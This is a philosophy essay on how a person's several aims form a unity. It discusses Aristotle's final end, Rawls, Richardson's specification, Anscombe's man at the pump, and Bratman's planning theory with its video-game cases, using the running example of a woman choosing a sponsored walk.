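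The disagreement extends to Aristotle's definition of the human good as virtuous activity. He adds that if there are several virtues, the activity must express "the best and most complete" of them. According to Baker (2019), in *What is ‘the best and most perfect virtue’?*, monists usually take this phrase to mean theoretical wisdom alone, while inclusivists take it to mean all the virtues together. Ackrill supports the inclusive reading with a parallel passage in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle contrasts complete virtue with virtues that are only parts. But "best" is an odd word for a collection. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle’s Ergon Argument*, defends a reading on which the human good is the best achievement of a human being.

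The monists need to explain how someone could act bravely or generously for the sake of contemplation. Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), accepts that happiness in the best life consists of contemplation alone. On his reading, other goods are worth having partly because they support contemplation, which they can do without being parts of it. Gabriel Richardson Lear, in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (2004), proposes that one activity can also be for the sake of another by approximating it. When an amateur choir tries to sing a mass as a great choir would, its singing is worthwhile in itself but takes its standard from the better performance. In Lear's view, virtuous action approximates contemplation because the person who acts well grasps the truth about what to do.

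Brown (2022) observes in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle* that the *Ethics* explains the self-sufficiency of happiness in two ways. In the first book, a self-sufficient good must be enough for someone with a family and fellow citizens. In the tenth, Aristotle praises contemplation because a wise man can do it with little help. Ackrill's reading fits the first book better and Kraut's fits the tenth, which makes Hardie's diagnosis of confusion hard to dismiss. It also matters which kind of last end Mara has. If it is inclusive, time with her father can be part of it. If it is dominant and consists of something else, she must ask what that time contributes to it, even if she also values his company for itself.

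### The case against a dominant end

A dominant end is attractive mainly because it would settle conflicts. A person who wanted one thing above all could compare any two plans by asking which gave her more of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopts Hardie's terms and argues that this approach sacrifices too much. He admits that subordinating every aim to one does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but he thinks it strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad". He holds that human aims are heterogeneous and that a person who serves only one of them has disfigured herself for the sake of system.

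Rawls's example is Ignatius of Loyola, for whom serving God was the only reason to prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one. Rawls thinks an end like this sounds reasonable only because it is vague. Unless we know what God wants, serving him is compatible with almost any way of living. If someone names a definite goal, such as wealth or political power, the fanaticism is plain. The man who ranks every job and house by the money he will have when he retires is a mild case, and he would judge even a trip to his sister's wedding by its cost.

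This is an appeal to intuition, and Rawls presents it as one. The retirement saver isn't inconsistent, and we could only tell him that he is missing a great deal. The objection is also weaker against Kraut's Aristotle, who wants friendship and virtue for themselves as well as for something higher. But even he must say what happens when these aims conflict. If a philosopher would leave a friend in trouble for another hour of contemplation, Rawls's complaint applies to him too. Otherwise, contemplation is not the only thing that settles his conflicts.

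### The case against an inclusive end

An inclusive end avoids fanaticism, but it may do so by having very little content. Someone who wants exercise, her father's company and money for a hospice can say that she wants one thing, all three together, but she has only joined them with "and". The list gives her no basis for deciding what to give up when she can't have as much of each as she would like.

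Ackrill's holiday is more than a list of activities, because the idea of a good holiday limits how much golf belongs in it. A week of golf from dawn to dusk every day might be a bad holiday, since a good one needs some rest and variety. Our idea of a good life is much less definite, and people who agree that it includes friendship and work may disagree completely about how to combine them.

Aristotle says that people deliberate about means, not ends, and compares them to a geometer working backwards from the figure he wants to construct. But when Aristotle discusses what a person should endure for what gain, he is describing someone who has to decide how much her different ends matter to her. Hardie calls this setting up an inclusive end, and recognizes that it requires a different kind of thought from deliberating about means. He does not explain how a person could do it well or badly, and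 without that, her final arrangement of ends might be no more rational than any other.

### Making ends more definite

Henry Richardson's explanation in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) starts from the fact that most ends are indefinite. The end of exercise, for example, leaves open how much, what kind, and with whom. A person whose ends conflict can sometimes resolve the conflict by making one or more of them more definite, which Richardson calls specification. Specification differs from finding a means. Someone who decides she wants to exercise in company has a clearer idea of her end, but she has not found a way to achieve it.

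In an earlier article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), Richardson limits what counts as a specification. Whatever satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one. The new version must also add something substantive and relevant to the original, such as when, how, why or with whom. "To raise money for the hospice by walking" specifies "to raise money for the hospice", but "to wish the hospice well" does not, because Mara could do that without raising any money.

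Suppose the hospice cared for Mara's mother, and Mara's father now finds it hard to talk about her mother unless he is doing something else. With this in mind, Mara might specify her three aims as follows.

| Original aim | More definite aim |
|---|---|
| To exercise | To spend a couple of hours being active outdoors, at a pace her father can manage |
| To spend time with her father | To do something with him that makes it easier for him to talk |
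| To raise money for the hospice | To raise money with him, in memory of her mother |

The conflict has gone because the walk achieves all three aims. The race achieves none, since she would run at her own pace and without her father. Lunch gives her his company, though perhaps not much conversation, and achieves neither of the other two aims. She did not have to decide how much exercise to trade for company. Nor did she have to find a last end above all three aims, although she now has a better answer than "and" if someone asks how they are related.

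She could have specified her aims differently. She might want hard running for exercise, because she has entered a marathon in the autumn, and want to raise as much money as one event can bring in. Both aims favour the race. She might then decide that seeing her father every week is what matters, and have lunch with him on Sunday. But Sunday lunch does not satisfy an aim to see him on Saturday, so on Richardson's conditions seeing him weekly is not a specification of that aim. She has gone back to a more general end, spending time with her father, and specified it in a new way.

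Richardson chooses between specifications by their coherence. A good specification makes a person's ends support each other more, taking into account everything she accepts on reflection. The first set does this well. Her mother's death explains why she chose this hospice and why she wants her father there, and his company gives her a reason to walk rather than run. In the second set, the marathon explains the running and the sponsorship is convenient, but neither has anything to do with her father.

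Coherence alone is too easy to achieve, because Mara could choose lunch first and then change her aims to match. She could decide that the exercise she wants is the stroll from the car to the restaurant, and that the money she wants to raise is whatever change she leaves in a collecting tin by the door. Lunch would then satisfy all three aims, and each new aim would even meet Richardson's conditions. So a specification should also preserve what she wanted from the original end. If she wanted exercise because her doctor had warned her about her heart, a long walk might do, but the stroll won't. She should also be prepared to keep to the new version when it is inconvenient. If she would drop "with my father" as soon as a friend offered her a lift to the race, she never really had that aim.

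Even these tests may leave more than one answer. If Mara has trained for months, the marathon is as much a part of her life as her mother's memory, and the second set of aims is also coherent. The race would still give her far more exercise than the walk. If she wanted to run hard, describing her aim as a gentle walk does not make up for the difference. It only means that she has stopped aiming to run hard, and she may have good reason to regret that.

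## One action done for a series of reasons

Aristotle and Aquinas traced a person's aims towards a last end, whereas Elizabeth Anscombe starts with something a person is doing now. She rejects Aristotle's proof of a single final end, but in *Intention* (1957) she argues that there would be no such thing as intentional action unless people did at least some things for a series of reasons. She counts something done for such a series as one action, and she explains how the person doing it can have both one intention and several.

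### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping drinking water into a house with a hand pump. Someone has put a slow poison in the source and told him about it. The people in the house run a murderous government, and the poisoner expects better men to take over when they die. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, notes that Anscombe wrote in the aftermath of the Second World War, and he takes the man to be a member of the underground who is trying to kill the Nazi cabinet.

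Anscombe's method is to ask a person why he is doing what he is doing. People use "Why?" to request different things, as Speaks (2004) shows in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, we may be asking for her evidence, and she can answer that she saw a sign. If the lights go out, we are asking for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, we are asking for his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when this request for a reason applies to it. The request doesn't apply if the person didn't know he was doing the thing, or if it was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg as someone falls asleep. An action is still intentional if the person answers "For no particular reason".

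The man at the pump can truly be described as moving his arm, contracting certain muscles and casting a shadow. If someone asks why he is casting a shadow, he may say he hadn't noticed, so his action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally.

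The descriptions under which the man's action is intentional form an ordered series. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further description of what he is doing, and one can then ask "Why?" about that description.

| What the man is doing | Why? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Moving his arm up and down | To pump water | |
| B. Pumping water | To replenish the house's supply | By moving his arm |
| C. Replenishing the supply | To poison the people inside | By pumping |
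| D. Poisoning the people inside | To bring down the government | By replenishing the supply |

The answers to "How?" are the same descriptions in reverse order. If the man first says that he is poisoning the people in the house, an onlooker can ask how, and the man can explain about the water supply, then the pump, then the movement of his arm.

The man need not run through any of this in his head. Anscombe thinks it absurd to suppose that people set out their reasoning in full whenever they act. McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention* quotes her remark that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning "describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". A man who has pumped every morning for years may be thinking about his breakfast while he pumps. His action still has this order if he could give the answers when asked.

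### Why there is only one action

Anscombe counts one action here because the man does nothing extra to make each further description true. Because his hand is on the pump handle, moving his arm is pumping. Since the pump feeds the cistern, pumping is also replenishing the supply, and since the water contains poison, replenishing the supply is poisoning the people who drink it. Each description takes in more of the circumstances than the last, but they all describe what he does with his arm.

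By contrast, the cook who makes a salad by chopping, slicing and tossing has to finish one step before going on to another. Millgram treats sequences like hers as a special case of a more general pattern in which actions are nested inside one another. An action can fit a further description even if nothing else happens later. In an example he takes from J. L. Austin, someone says a few words that in the circumstances are a promise, and the promise immediately restores a friendship.

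Anscombe raises a difficulty about when the poisoning happens. Suppose the man pumps on Tuesday and the people in the house fall ill a month later. If he poisoned them on Tuesday, they were still well when he did it, but if he poisoned them a month later, he may have done it in his sleep. Tuesday is the better answer, because by that evening he has done everything he will ever do to poison them. It sounds odd only because nobody could yet know that the description was true. In the same way, a woman may give birth to a future prime minister, though nobody can describe the birth that way until fifty years later.

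Some philosophers prefer to say that the man performs four actions. They then have to explain why he could stop work after the first, and the natural explanation is that he did the other three by doing it. This explanation gives the same order as the table, so anyone interested in how his aims fit together can accept either count.

Whether we count one action or several matters more when someone tries to minimize what he did. As Rachael Wiseman explains, Anscombe wrote *Intention* while publicly opposing Oxford's decision to award an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. A man who signs an order to bomb a city can truthfully say that he was signing his name, but that doesn't make the bombing a separate action by someone else. We can also hold a person responsible under a description that he did not intend. If a boy throws a baseball and breaks a window,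 we want to know whether he knew or should have known that he was breaking it, as the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* points out.

### How the last intention takes in the others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing something intentionally from the further intention with which someone does it. For example, someone may type intentionally with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. Anscombe uses this distinction to count the pumping man's intentions. He has four in the sense that his action is intentional under four descriptions, but there is only one intention with which he does it all, to poison the people inside.

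The last intention includes the others because it answers "Why?" at every stage. If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he can say "To poison them". This answer omits the pump and the water supply but still gives his reason for moving his arm. Which intention counts as the last depends on how far the questions have gone. If he adds that he is poisoning them to bring down the government, then that is the intention with which he pumps.

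The last intention also guides what he does if something goes wrong. In one of Millgram's examples, water is leaking from a hole in the pipe. The man could plug the hole or carry the water up in a bucket. He could also walk to the house and poison the milk in the bottles on the porch. Poisoning the milk wouldn't help someone who only wanted to fill the cistern, but it is a good substitute for this man because he wanted the cistern full only in order to poison the people who drink from it.

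A person cannot extend the series just by naming something he would like. If he says he is doing one thing to bring about another, he must be ready to withdraw the claim when he accepts that the first won't lead to the second. Someone who knows his camera is in the basement can't be going upstairs to fetch it. The pumping man hopes a change of government will lead to a perfect society, but he has no idea how. Millgram says the action therefore stops at the change of government.

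The perfect society still helps to explain why the man acts. Millgram uses Anscombe's term "desirability characterisation" for an answer that describes what is good about an action without naming anything further the person is doing. A woman in a queue at an amusement park is waiting in order to buy a ticket, and buying a ticket in order to ride the roller coaster. If someone asks why she wants to ride it, she says that it's fun. Having fun is not another thing she will do after the ride, and it would be strange to ask what she wants fun for. We can ask what is fun about the ride, but then we are asking for more detail about the same answer.

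### Whether the man can choose his answers

Suppose the man at the pump is the regular workman, who knows he is poisoning people but says he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. If this is true, he pumps to replenish the supply and replenishes it to earn his wages. Poisoning people is neither his aim nor his means to it, so by Anscombe's test he does not intend it, though he is still to blame for carrying on.

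But the agent's account of what he intends has to be true. Anscombe denies that a person can settle what he intends by announcing it, and asking "How?" can help to show when he is wrong. If the poisoner is paying the workman a bonus to keep the poisoned water flowing, the workman earns the bonus by supplying poisoned water. Supplying it therefore belongs to the series, even if he prefers to think only about the money.

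Speaks raises the harder case of someone who deceives himself about why he is acting. A man may sincerely say that he is visiting his rich uncle out of affection when he is really after the inheritance. Anscombe tries to define intentional action by what the agent knows without observing himself, and Speaks sees no way for that definition to handle this case. The case does less damage to the idea that an action's descriptions have an order. The nephew's answers are evidence of the order, and his conduct may be better evidence. If his visits stop on the day his uncle changes the will, we have good reason to think he described the series wrongly.

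### Aims that do not form a series

Anscombe imagines the man doing other things with the pump handle as he works. Suppose he also makes the pump click out the rhythm of a song. The question "Why are you moving your arm?" now has two answers, and each leads to a different series of reasons. He is pumping to replenish the supply, which he does to earn his wages, and he is beating out a rhythm to amuse the gardener's little girl.

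Neither of these last two intentions includes the other. He is pumping to earn his wages, and he is doing it in such an odd rhythm to amuse the girl. "To earn my wages" is therefore the wrong answer to "Why are you beating out that rhythm?", as "To amuse the girl" is to "Why are you replenishing the supply?" If the girl goes indoors, he will probably keep pumping but drop the rhythm, and if his employer sends him home, he can still drum the song on the fence.

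Anscombe can still say that the workman performs one action, because there is only one movement of his arm. So she can explain how one action can have unrelated aims, which Aquinas also allowed. But his answers to the question "Why?" identify two intentions with which he acts, and nothing else in her account makes them one.

Mara's aims for Saturday are unrelated in a different way. Each could explain why she goes on the walk at all, and none is only about how she walks. If someone asks why she is walking, she can say that she wants exercise, that she wants to see her father, or that she is raising money for the hospice. She does all three by walking, but she isn't exercising in order to raise money, or raising money in order to see her father.

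When reasons form a series, the failure of one step removes the point of the steps leading to it, whereas separate reasons can remain when one is lost. The man who finds that the pipe is broken has no reason to keep pumping unless he can mend it. If Mara's sponsorship fell through, she would still have two reasons for the walk.

Mara's aims could have formed a series if her reasons had been slightly different. If her father volunteered at the hospice and she wanted to please him, she might walk to raise money and raise money to please him. Pleasing him would then be the intention with which she did the rest.

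Mara's answers also don't explain why she chose the walk over the race. The race would have given her exercise and money for the hospice, so "Why are you running?" would have had two good answers. We can learn her aims from her answers, but not how she compared the walk with an alternative that would have served two of those aims better.

Desirability characterisations do not fill this gap. Millgram's example is a father who takes his daughter on a ferris wheel because it is fun and because he wants to be a good parent. The ride has two points, and he need not enjoy himself to be a good parent. Millgram asks whether an action can have so many points that they become a burden, and says that as far as he knows Anscombe never addresses this. Her account also doesn't cover what the father should do if his daughter is terrified of heights, so that riding for fun conflicts with being a good parent.

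### Whether intentions can be counted

Richard Scheer (1996), in *What I Will Do and What I Intend To Do*, thinks that anyone who treats intentions as things of some sort will have trouble counting them. Someone with two bills on her desk might say that her intention is to pay one and that her intention is to ignore the other. She might also say that her intention is to pay one and ignore the other. It would be odd to argue whether she had two intentions or one. A teacher may intend to do eight things today, but if he announced that he had "just eight intentions at present", people would think he was joking.

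Later, in *The 'Mental State' Theory of Intentions* (2004), Scheer proposes that an intention is roughly the course of action a person has adopted, not a state of mind that causes her to act. The difficulty of counting intentions gives this view only limited support, because nobody can say how many beliefs a person has either. If she believes that there are nine chairs in a room, it isn't clear whether her belief that there are more than three is a separate belief, yet few people conclude that she has no state of mind about the chairs. Scheer's examples do show that we can't say how many intentions a person has until we say what counts as one.

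Anscombe's distinction gives two ways to count an agent's intentions. A court may care about each description under which a defendant's action was intentional, while a friend who wants to know what someone is up to may only need the last term of the series. The two counts can differ without conflicting, just as a novel in three volumes can be counted as one book or three.

This works for the pumping man because his intentions form a series. The case of the woman with the bills is harder, since she can join any two intentions with "and". One test is whether one intention depends on the other. If she is ignoring the second bill so that she can afford the first, she does both with one intention. If she would have ignored the second anyway, because that bill is a mistake, she has two intentions, even if she states them in one sentence. By the same test, Mara performs one action on Saturday with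 three intentions if none of her three aims depends on the others.

Someone who thinks of intentions as states of mind, as Bratman does, can use the same test. Anscombe denies that an intention is something extra that a person adds to her movements. Millgram reports Anton Ford's comparison of "intentional action" to "genuine currency". Nobody makes a banknote genuine by adding an ingredient to it. Millgram is not convinced that Anscombe's arguments refute the view that intentions are states of mind, because a state of mind could represent the whole order from A to D and direct the man's arm accordingly. He is right, so the order in the table doesn't depend on which view is correct.

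### Actions that do not fit the series

Millgram ends by questioning how much of what people do has the structure of the pumping example. Anscombe already allows that people sometimes do things for no reason, and he doesn't count this against her. He is more interested in activities in which people don't quite know what they are doing. People learning a new skill go through a stage like this, as do many artists. Talbot Brewer describes activities in which a person keeps improving her understanding of what she is aiming at, and Millgram suggests that writing a paper can be one of them. Some people even choose to play video games that make them clumsy. Children who avoid the cracks in the pavement are following a pattern, but Millgram doesn't think they see it as a means to anything.

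Most of these cases fit the series better than they first appear to. A beginner at the potter's wheel may have no idea why the clay has just collapsed, but she can say that she was pressing it to make the sides thinner, in order to make a bowl. Her reasons still form a series, and she is just bad at one of the steps. A painter trying out a colour can say he wants to see how it looks next to the blue. The man who plays a clumsy video game flails about on purpose because he finds it funny.

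The child on the pavement is like the workman with his rhythm. On her way to school, she takes a long step. If someone asks why, she can say that she was avoiding a crack, and if they ask why she avoids the cracks, she can say that it's a game. These answers form a short series of reasons alongside the series that ends with her getting to school. Millgram is still right that avoiding the cracks gives her whole walk a pattern that getting to school does not explain.

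Brewer's activities are the hardest case for Anscombe's account. Suppose a woman starts an essay to defend her late teacher's reputation. Halfway through, she realises that he was wrong, and she now wants to understand how such a clever man made that mistake. She could have answered "Why are you writing?" on any day of the six months she spent on the essay, but her answer in March would have been different from her answer in August. The series of reasons she had on a given morning shows what made that morning's work part of one action with one intention. It is much less clear that a single final intention covered the whole six months, because for half of that time she did not have the intention she finished with.

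## One consistent plan for many intentions

Anscombe explains intention by starting with what a person is already doing, while Bratman starts with what she intends to do later, because he thinks plans for the future show most clearly what intentions are for. If Mara decides on Monday to go on the sponsored walk, she can tell her father when to be ready, start asking for sponsors, and turn down an invitation to lunch. On this view, her aims are unified when she can carry them all out under one plan, even if they serve no further shared end and no single description covers them all.

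Philosophers once treated an intention mainly as the result of deliberation. Roy (2008) explains in *Thinking before Acting* that, on the planning theory, an intention also shapes later deliberation by ruling out some options and directing the person towards the means she needs. A plan can even settle a choice between equally attractive options. If Mara likes two routes equally, her father can work out where to park from her decision to start at the north gate, but not from her desires.

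### What planning requires of intentions

Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if she could put them all into one plan without contradicting herself. They are strongly consistent if she could also carry out the whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. Suppose Mara intends to finish the walk and to return a friend's bicycle by noon. These intentions don't contradict each other, so they are weakly consistent. But if she believes that the walk ends at eleven and that her friend lives two hours away, they are not strongly consistent.

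An agent's intentions are weakly consistent if all the things she intends could be true together. They are strongly consistent if all those things could be true together with everything she believes. Bratman thinks rational intentions are strongly consistent, other things being equal.

A related demand is agglomeration. On the account in *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025), if someone would be making a mistake by knowingly combining her intentions into a larger one, she is already making a mistake by knowingly holding them separately. So if Mara can rationally intend to go on the walk and rationally intend to return the bicycle, it should not be irrational for her to intend to do both. She need not form the larger intention. She also need not decide which of the two matters more, so agglomeration requires much less unity than a last end does.

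Bratman uses agglomeration to reject the theory that intending to do something includes believing that one is more likely than not to do it. Suppose Mara thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing the walk and, independently, a 60% chance of raising £500, so she believes each is more likely than not. Her chance of doing both is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. On this theory, she could rationally intend each but not both, which violates agglomeration.

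Plans also have to include the means to what a person intends. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, gives a standard version of this demand, means-end coherence. If someone intends an end, and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, then rationality requires her to intend the means. The second "intends" is there for a reason. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, quotes John Broome's example of a traveller who has to wake at six to catch a flight to Venice. His neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning, so he doesn't have to intend to wake up. He will wake up anyway. (Sergio Tenenbaum, who thinks that an account of rational action can do without future-directed intentions, applies a similar demand to what a person is already doing, as Brunero notes.)

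Desires aren't subject to any of these demands. Bratman's example of the basketball game and the unfinished paper showed this for consistency, and Mara can also want to run a marathon without wanting to train for one. A desire doesn't settle what she will do, so neither she nor her father has to plan around it. If she *intended* both the walk and the race, she would have no good answer when he asked whether to come. Bratman's original reason for demanding consistency is that people form intentions in advance largely to coordinate, and inconsistent intentions serve that purpose badly.

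Some philosophers explain the demand for consistent intentions through beliefs. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, these "cognitivists" hold that the requirements actually apply to the beliefs associated with a person's intentions. If Mara believes she will do whatever she intends to do, inconsistent intentions give her inconsistent beliefs, which everyone agrees are a fault.

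But people sometimes intend things without believing that they will do them. In Bratman's example, a man intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home, but he knows that he tends to ride on without thinking once he is on his bicycle. He doesn't believe that he will stop, or that he won't. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) wonders how intentions can help people coordinate if they don't expect to act on them, and why such intentions would have to be consistent. The worry is fair when the doubt is serious, since nobody should count on this man to bring home a birthday present. Still, a plan can be useful before anyone is confident of it. The cyclist can tie a ribbon to his handlebars as a reminder, which he would have no reason to do unless he already intended to stop.

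### Three video games

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, the seemingly obvious claim that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it. He does so by imagining himself playing video games.

In the simplest game he guides a missile towards a target. He is good at such games, but this one is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in the way he was trying to, and because of his skill. He therefore hits it intentionally, and we can say that he intended to hit it. This intention was consistent with his beliefs, because he doubted that he would succeed but did not believe that he would fail.

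Now he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. His failure at one game doesn't make his success at the other less intentional. He was trying equally hard at both, so if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2. The two intentions are still consistent, because he could have hit both targets.

Finally, he learns that someone has linked the games. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he can't hit both, and if he is about to hit them simultaneously, the machines shut down. He plays both anyway because he thinks the extra chance of hitting one is worth the risk. Suppose he has an independent 30% chance of hitting each target and, in the worst case for him, the machines shut down whenever both shots would have succeeded. If he plays one game, he wins 30% of the time. If he plays both, he wins when exactly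 one shot succeeds, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

If his chance of hitting each target is *p*, he wins with probability *p* by playing one game and 2*p*(1 − *p*) by playing both. Playing both is better whenever *p* is less than one half, so trying for both makes sense only because the games are hard. If *p* were 80%, he would win just 32% of the time by playing both, and he should choose one target instead.

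Suppose that he plays the linked games and hits target 1. Bratman's argument then runs:

- He hits target 1 intentionally, just as he did before.
- On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it.
- He treated the two targets alike, so he must also have intended to hit target 2.
- He knew that he couldn't hit both, so his intentions were not strongly consistent and he was irrational.
- But he wasn't irrational. Playing both games was a good idea.

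Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player hits target 1 intentionally without having intended to hit it.

A defender of the Simple View could say that all the player does intentionally is hit *one of* the two targets, which he can consistently intend. Bratman agrees that this would correctly describe someone with a single gun who could only fire in the general direction of two targets close together. But the player watches each target separately, adjusts each hand to what he sees, and stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit that particular target.

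The player gets the best chance of the reward by trying for both targets, and Bratman sees no need for him to intend flatly to hit each one as well. The reward therefore gives him no special reason to have inconsistent intentions. It would also be odd to exempt him from consistency because his intentions concern what he is doing now. He may have planned the games as part of his day, and people don't think beliefs about the present can be less consistent than beliefs about the future.

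### Pursuing rival aims

Bratman suggests that the player may intend to try to hit each target, to hit each one if he can, or just to hit one of the two. Hitting target 1 is then in the "motivational potential" of the player's intention, which means that he could do it intentionally while carrying that intention out. Bratman admits that the term is only a placeholder for an explanation. For cases like the video game, he suggests that a person does something intentionally if, roughly, he wants to do it and for that reason intends to try, he does it in the course of trying, he does it in the way he was trying to, and his success depends in the right way on his skill.

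The difference between intending something and doing it intentionally also appears in cases without rival aims. A marathon runner may know that the race will wear down her shoes, which are a family heirloom. If she notices this as she runs, Bratman thinks she wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to. If the course wore them down less than she expected, she would not look for another way to ruin them. On Brock's reading of Aquinas, by contrast, a sawmaker who knows that iron rusts does intend to make a saw that is prone to rust. Bratman's test suits planning better because it depends on what the runner would go on to arrange.

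Bratman's distinction explains how people can pursue rival aims with a consistent plan. A woman might apply for a job in Leeds and another in Bristol, knowing that she can take only one. If she intended to take both, her plans would conflict. But she may intend only to apply for both, which she can do consistently. She then prepares for two interviews but doesn't sign a lease in either city.

Hugh McCann, in *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991), doubts that it helps to describe the player as having goals rather than intentions. The player has the goal of hitting target 1 and the goal of hitting target 2. He gives time and attention to both, looks for ways to achieve them, and counts himself successful if he achieves either. If people have to keep their intentions consistent because they have to organise what they do, it is hard to see why they shouldn't have to keep their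 goals consistent for the same reason. The player's goals conflict as much as any intentions could, so if he is still rational, perhaps rational people can have conflicting intentions too.

Núñez sets out a stronger form of the argument, in which having a goal is the same as intending to achieve it. On this view, to intend to hit target 1 is to be settled on pursuing that goal. So if it is rational for the player to be settled on both goals, it is rational for him to intend both.

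Bratman can answer that goals and intentions affect a person's other plans differently, and point to the job applications as an example. But the applicant may be cautious about leases just because she doubts she will get either job. Someone who intends to finish a marathon, but isn't sure she can, may put off booking the celebration for the same reason. How far an aim constrains a person's other plans depends partly on how confident she is of achieving it, so we can't conclude from the applicant's caution that her attitude is something other than intention.

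Núñez proposes a norm that people can accept even if McCann is right. Compare:

- *End Consistency*: if you intend one end and believe that achieving a second would prevent it, you don't intend the second.
- *End-Intention Consistency*: if you intend one end and believe that *intending* a second would prevent it, you don't intend the second.

This follows the donkey example, where the traveller had to wake up but didn't have to intend to. If the player intends to hit both targets, he breaks the first norm, because hitting target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1. He doesn't break the second, because merely intending to hit target 2 wouldn't prevent him from hitting target 1. If target 2 were so easy that he would certainly hit it once he intended to, he would break both norms. Most everyday plans are like the easy target. Mara is confident that she will run the race if she intends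 to, so she can't rationally intend to run it while she still intends to go on the walk.

The weaker norm also handles what Sam Shpall calls the calendar paradox, a complication that Bratman (2017) acknowledges in *Rational Planning Agency*. Suppose a woman has a hundred appointments this year and a 99% chance of keeping each, independently of the others. Her chance of keeping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. She would be sensible to believe that she will miss at least one, but then her intentions are not strongly consistent with her beliefs, yet nobody would tell her to cancel an appointment. She satisfies End-Intention Consistency because she doesn't think that intending to keep any one appointment will make her miss another. Bratman can avoid faulting her only by allowing exceptions to the demand for strong consistency.

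Núñez doesn't claim that the weaker norm is correct, and adopting it alone has the drawback that agglomeration would fail. The player could rationally intend to hit target 1 and intend to hit target 2, but he could not rationally intend to hit both. Whether we call his attitudes "intentions" is partly a matter of terminology. On either view, he can plan to aim at both targets but not to hit both.

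### Partial intentions

Richard Holton thinks cases like this call for a different sort of intention. In his example, which Archer quotes, a man has badly overdue library books and will lose his borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews them today. He could drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but he knows that with his head full of ideas he is likely to cycle straight past. He could renew them online from home, but only if he brings his laptop, which he would otherwise leave at work. So he sets off with the books and the laptop in his bag.

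Archer calls the man Richard and asks what he intends. A good answer has to explain why Richard is not irrational to have two plans that exclude each other. It also has to explain why he would be irrational to decide to leave the books or the laptop behind while he keeps both plans. Archer finds that the ordinary descriptions explain only one of these.

| What Richard might intend | Is he consistent? | Must he pack both? |
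|---|---|---|
| To return the books, and to renew them | No | Yes |
| To return or renew the books | Yes | No |
| To return the books, and to renew them if he fails to | Yes | No, according to Archer |
| Partially to return them, and partially to renew them | Yes | Yes |

Holton calls an intention partial if the person has at least one alternative intention meant to achieve the same end. He models this on partial belief. Someone can reasonably be 45% confident that it will rain and 55% confident that it won't, even though both can't happen. Holton thinks we should accept partial intentions that conflict in the same way. If partial intentions are also subject to means-end coherence, then Richard has to pack the books for one plan and the laptop for the other.

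Archer objects that the comparison with belief fails. A man can be unsure whether he will get a promotion without ever having thought about not getting it. His doubt is a feature of one attitude, whereas Richard has a partial intention only if he has a second intention. Archer concludes that Holton has described the cases that partial intentions should explain but hasn't said what a partial intention is. This seems right, since if two intentions are partial just because there are two of them, calling them partial doesn't explain why they can conflict.

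Archer proposes that Richard intends to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them, much as Bratman's player might intend to try for both targets. The proposal fits Richard less well, because the player tries for both targets at the same moment, while Richard will try to renew the books only if he has already forgotten to return them. Renewing them is his backup plan, so the natural description is that he intends to renew the books if he fails to return them.

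Archer rejects that description because, in elementary logic, "if I don't return them, I renew them" is equivalent to "I return them or I renew them". Richard could make this true just by returning the books, so he wouldn't need the laptop. But conditional intentions don't seem to work like this. A ship's captain who intends to launch the lifeboats if the ship sinks has to carry lifeboats, even though she intends to stay afloat. She is preparing for a possibility she takes seriously, and so is Richard. If means-end coherence also applies to the means a person would need in such a possibility, he has to pack the laptop, and an ordinary intention explains his behaviour without any partial ones.

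Núñez's weaker norm would also allow Richard to intend, without qualification, both to return the books and to renew them, because he doesn't believe that intending to renew them will stop him from returning them. He would have to give up one of these plans only if he thought having a backup would make him careless enough to forget to go to the library.

### Whether there is any reason to be consistent

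None of this explains why inconsistent intentions should matter in themselves. Planning is useful, and people who plan do better if they are mostly consistent. But a habit can be useful in general even if there isn't a reason to follow it every time. Suppose Mara intends to spend Sunday clearing out the shed and also intends to spend it at the seaside. She knows she can't do both, but nobody is relying on her, and on Sunday morning she will do whichever she feels like. It isn't obvious what harm she has done by intending both.

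Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), and Niko Kolodny, in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), deny that there is any requirement to be coherent as such. Raz argues that if an end is worth pursuing, the reasons for pursuing it are already reasons for doing what helps to achieve it. If the end is worthless, adopting it creates no reason to take the means. A person who ignores the means to her own ends may be reasoning badly, but Raz regards this as a malfunction, not the violation of a special principle.

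Kolodny treats consistency in a similar way. When conflicting intentions are a mistake, he thinks the person's reasons explain why. One of the things she intends may not be worth doing, or she may waste effort by starting on both. Where there is no such fault, he sees nothing to regret except a lack of what he calls "psychic tidiness". The linked video games support this view, because the player does better by pursuing two incompatible goals at once, and nobody who understands the game thinks worse of the player for it.

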